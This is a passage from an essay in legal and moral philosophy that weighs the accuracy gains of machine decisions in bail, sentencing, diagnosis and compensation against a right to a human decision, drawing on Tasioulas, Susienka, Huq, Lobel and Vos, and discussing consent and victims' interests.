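Keeping the decision with the two asylum judges would sacrifice much more accuracy. Because they received their cases at random, they presumably saw similar applicants. If every application has one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 83 per cent, the gap between their grant rates of 5 and 88 per cent, whatever share of applicants deserved asylum. Their average error rate was therefore at least 41.5 per cent. If a machine were wrong in 10 per cent of cases, human ownership of a decision would have to be worth nearly a third as much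 as avoiding a mistake, and a mistake could send a refugee back to be killed. These two judges are the extremes, but the judge's ownership of the decision would be little comfort to an applicant assigned to the stricter one.

Courts also make two kinds of mistake, wrongful detentions and wrongful releases. Suppose the judges' 900 mistakes consist of 500 wrongful detentions and 400 wrongful releases, and the machine's 700 consist of 550 and 150. The machine still makes 200 fewer mistakes, but it wrongly detains 50 more people. If a wrongful detention is more than five times as bad as a wrongful release, the judges do less harm even if human ownership of the decision has no value. Stern mentions a similar criticism of COMPAS, that it is more likely to lead to jailing someone who would not have reoffended than to releasing someone who does reoffend.

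Nobody can count these mistakes directly, since a man in jail cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* suggests comparing human and robot judges by how well they match the decisions of appeal judges. This makes the comparison possible, but a machine could score well by repeating the appeal judges' errors. Tasioulas's point about acceptable variation also affects the count. If either answer was defensible in 150 of the cases that the court counts as human mistakes, and in none of the machine's, the real difference is 50 mistakes, and ownership needs to be worth only half a per cent of a mistake.

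### If the human decision is a right

Many people who believe in a right to a human decision would refuse to do this calculation. Tasioulas gives a reason to distrust such sums. If morality only required adding up people's preferences, the preferences of a large enough crowd of bloodthirsty Romans could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions. If ownership is a right, each of the 10,000 defendants has a claim to an owned decision, and the court can't ignore that claim just to lower its error rate. Few people would abolish a defendant's right to speak before sentencing, even if a study found that judges predicted reoffending better without hearing him.

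But the people who would gain from the machine are in jail and shouldn't be. Refusing to add up losses across people doesn't clearly favour the judges either. If we compare complaints one person at a time, a man whom the court wrongly jails for fifty days has a far stronger complaint than a man whom a machine correctly sends home.

The defender of the right must therefore also claim that a court wrongs a defendant by denying him an owned decision, but not merely by using a less accurate procedure than it could have. This is plausible up to a point. No court uses the most accurate procedure money could buy, and people don't usually think this wrongs every defendant. The claim is harder to accept when the more accurate procedure is cheaper and ready to use, and the court has turned it down on the defendant's behalf.

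The difference of 200 also understates how many people could object. If the judges and the machine would both be wrong about the same 600 people, the judges wrongly detain 300 others whom the machine would have released. They also spare 100 whom it would have wrongly detained. An honest official would have to tell each of the 300 that a machine would have released him, and that he spent fifty days in jail because the court owed him a decision from someone who could answer for it. The official could add that the judge will now answer to the detainee for her mistake. Some of the 300 might accept this. Others would reply that the right was meant to benefit them, and that nobody had asked whether they wanted it.

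A believer in rights can avoid the harshest version of this conversation by allowing that large enough gains override the right. The court might then keep its judges if they made 200 more mistakes than the machine, but not if they made 800 more, without having to decide how many mistakes each owned decision is worth. Neither Tasioulas nor Susienka defends an absolute right. Tasioulas expects the answer to vary between proposed uses. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, all things considered, and asks people who choose it to be honest about what they are giving up and to limit the damage. But neither indicates how many mistakes would be too many, and a court choosing between the judges and the machine needs at least a rough answer.

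Huq, a legal scholar who doubts that human deciders reliably treat people with dignity, would instead give the 300 a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court. He thinks this right would usually address worries about due process, privacy and discrimination better than a right to a human decision would. He also describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, went back to human decisions in 2018 after using a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. The city then found far fewer bad pipes for its effort. No one was passing judgement on the residents, so the change gave them little of what Susienka wants to protect, and some of them presumably kept dangerous pipes for longer.

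Orly Lobel, an American law professor, goes further. *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) includes a case for a right to automated decision-making, and a later summary of the idea (Lobel 2024) calls for rules that would *require* AI where it consistently outperforms people. Under such rules, one of the 300 could complain that the court had let a judge decide. Under Huq's right, someone whom the machine wrongly detained could complain if it was badly made, but perhaps not if it was well made and happened to be wrong about him. In that second case, he would be detained with no one to answer for the decision.

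### Diagnosis and sentencing

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Lobel finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on human involvement most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in such areas, including health care and transport. The worked example explains part of the puzzle. Higher stakes make a mistake worse, which favours the more accurate decider, but they also strengthen the person's claim that someone should own the decision. Whether a human should decide depends on the relative size of these two effects, which we can't infer from high stakes alone.

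Tasioulas thinks accuracy may be all-important in cancer diagnosis, and that it hardly matters whether a doctor or a machine provides it. In criminal sentencing, however, he thinks a robot judge would sacrifice something important, such as reciprocity among citizens, even if its sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human judge's. Volokh treats the two cases alike, arguing that we should use an entity that diagnoses reliably and accept as a judge one that writes sound judicial opinions.

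Good reasons support Tasioulas's view. Whether a tumour is malignant doesn't depend on what the doctor concludes, and in diagnosing it she isn't judging what the patient deserves. Both of them also want the truth from the scan. A judge, by contrast, has to settle the length of a sentence rather than discover it, and in doing so she tells the defendant what he deserves. Human ownership of the decision may therefore be worth a good deal more in sentencing than in diagnosis, where it may be worth so little that a machine with even slightly fewer errors should be preferred.

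Patients may not see it this way, since the people Formosa and colleagues surveyed felt more dehumanised by a diagnosis from an AI than by one from a human. But some may have been thinking of how they would hear the news. A hospital could let the machine read the scan and have a doctor give the patient the result in person.

The same hospital visit can involve both kinds of decision. Doctors must establish whether a woman's liver is failing, which is a question of fact, and her insurer must judge whether her claim for a transplant should be paid. In a bail case, a machine could estimate the chance that the defendant will reoffend, and a judge could decide whether that risk justifies jailing him when he has a young daughter. This would keep much of the machine's accuracy, provided the judge relied on its estimate of the risk and used her own judgement for the rest.

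It is less clear whether a human should decide compensation for injuries. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) says nobody can really tell him why AI shouldn't assess it from the published cases, when that would take a couple of minutes and a claimant may wait two years for a judge. Most claimants would probably prefer to get the money sooner. But someone who has lost a hand, particularly a pianist, may also care who decides what it was worth.

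### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

How much accuracy a right to a human decision sacrifices also depends on what the right allows people to do. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions and have a human decide, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision.

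The bail example shows how much the forms differ. The table assumes that 1,000 defendants would contest and 3,000 would opt out, that a reviewer decides each contested case afresh, and that the error rate stays at 9 per cent for people and 7 per cent for the machine, whichever cases they decide.

| Form of the right | What the defendant can do | Cases a person decides | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
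| No right | Nothing | 0 | 700 |
| To contest | Ask a person to decide again | 1,000 | 720 |
| To opt out | Choose a person from the start | 3,000 | 760 |
| To exclude machines | Nothing, since a person always decides | 10,000 | 900 |

Giving defendants a right to contest the machine's decision sacrifices the least accuracy. It may even correct some mistakes, because people whom the machine has wrongly detained are especially likely to object. But until the review, the defendant sits in jail on a decision that nobody owns. A review after six weeks would be nearly useless to someone facing fifty days in jail. The right also does nothing for people who are too frightened or too badly advised to use it. Pasquale thinks that the simple, low-stakes cases in which a later appeal is enough are relatively rare.

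A right to opt out gives the defendant a decision that a human owns from the beginning. Huq describes Article 22 of the GDPR as creating, on its face, a right of this kind. The great advantage of opting out is that the extra risk of wrongful detention falls on people who chose to take it, so none of the 300 could object that they weren't asked.

Excluding machines is the form of human decision-making that gives up the most accuracy, and the only one that exposes people to the extra risk of error whether or not they want a human to decide. It makes most sense where the person affected can't choose, as with a newborn in intensive care, or where a free choice would be hard to protect. It also keeps human judges in practice.

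All three forms require a clear line between human and machine decisions, and *The right to human decision* warns that there often isn't one. A defendant who opts for a human may get a judge who just signs the machine's recommendation. Vos, who finds this the most difficult part of the subject, expects that a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to check would end up approving them because of pressure on time and money. A right to opt out should therefore let the defendant ask for a judge who hasn't seen the recommendation.

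### Can a defendant consent to a machine?

Vos asked in 2025 whether criminals should be able to choose between a machine and a human before sentencing. His later speeches answer this for courts in general. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he argues that people should lose the right to a human judicial decision only with their fully informed consent, and only after careful debate and a change in the law. He distinguishes courts from other parts of government because courts are the last resort. The state may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the amount.

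In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Vos says that resisting machine-made judgments without such consent is an essential element of the rule of law. He does not object in principle to commercial parties agreeing to let a machine settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes in December 2025, though a human arbitrator reviews its draft awards. Volokh expects businesses to try AI arbitration first, because they care more about time and money than about human empathy. But he sees these agreements as a trial. If the machines did well enough, he would be willing to change constitutions so that courts could use them without asking each defendant.

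Consent fits the argument from respect quite well. If a court owes the defendant a judge who gives his life its proper weight, he can release it from that duty, just as he can plead guilty and give up his trial. Asking him treats him as someone who can weigh reasons. Susienka accepts this too, and wouldn't stop people who want AI judges from having them. Susienka mentions people who have suffered biased treatment in a country that has long applied its laws unequally, for whom choosing an AI judge may be a way of protecting their dignity.

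Free consent is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the court offers a man a machine's decision this afternoon or a judge's on Friday, and he will lose his job if he misses work tomorrow. He will probably choose the machine, but this doesn't show that he would rather have it decide. To make his choice free, the court would have to offer him a judge this afternoon as well. It would then need to keep enough judges on duty, which would use up much of the saving that made the machine attractive.

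Vos's own prediction raises the same problem. He expects acceptance of machine decisions in routine cases to "rapidly become automatic", because people will see how much faster and cheaper they are. If acceptance is automatic, few people will think about what they give up, and they may click "agree" as they do on a website's terms of use. A court could at least tell each defendant, in plain words, that its judges are wrong in about nine cases out of a hundred and its machine in about seven, and that if the machine is wrong, no one will be able to explain the decision as their own.

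Susienka's concession is also hard to reconcile with the argument that outsourcing hard decisions weakens both democracy and the people who used to make those decisions. A defendant can give up what the court owes him, but not the public's interest in having citizens who know how to judge. One defendant choosing the machine does not harm that interest, but if nine out of ten choose it, the court stops training judges, and the tenth defendant can only exercise his right to a human judge by accepting an inexperienced one. The public debate that Susienka calls for would have to consider these combined effects as well as each person's wishes.

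### Victims and other people with something at stake

A defendant's choice can also affect other people's safety. In the version of the example with mistakes in both directions, the judges wrongly release 400 people and the machine 150, so a defendant who insists on a judge slightly increases the risk that someone will be attacked. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so they can't be asked, and the legislature has to consider their interests when it decides which defendants may choose. This gives Vos another reason to require legislation as well as consent.

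Defendants could also use the choice to seek a more lenient decision, which has nothing to do with respect. If the machine always gives the same answer to the same file, a defence lawyer with a copy could learn its answer in advance. The defendant would then choose the machine if it was lenient, and otherwise choose a human judge in the hope of a kinder decision. The court could prevent this by keeping the program from lawyers and making defendants choose before anyone runs it.

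Known victims have a more personal interest, though Susienka concentrates on defendants because a sentence is explicitly about the defendant. The stranger beaten in the twelve-year case could adapt Tasioulas's argument from reciprocity. The state forbids him to take revenge and tells him to leave punishment to the courts, so he might reasonably want someone there who can explain why his attacker got twelve years and not fifteen.

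If so, the defendant's consent releases the court only from what it owes the defendant. In a civil dispute, the natural solution is to require both sides to agree. In a criminal case, a victim's veto would be hard to justify because it would force the defendant to run a higher risk of an unjust sentence so that the victim could have a human judge. The court is also not passing judgement on the victim at sentencing, so the victim has a weaker claim to a decision that a human owns.

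That changes when the court has to decide whether to believe her. If a woman accuses a man of rape and he says that she is lying, an acquittal may sound to her like a finding that she lied, even though it means only that the prosecution didn't prove its case. She then has nearly as much reason as the defendant to want people who have listened to her to decide the case, so his consent to a machine's verdict should not be enough.
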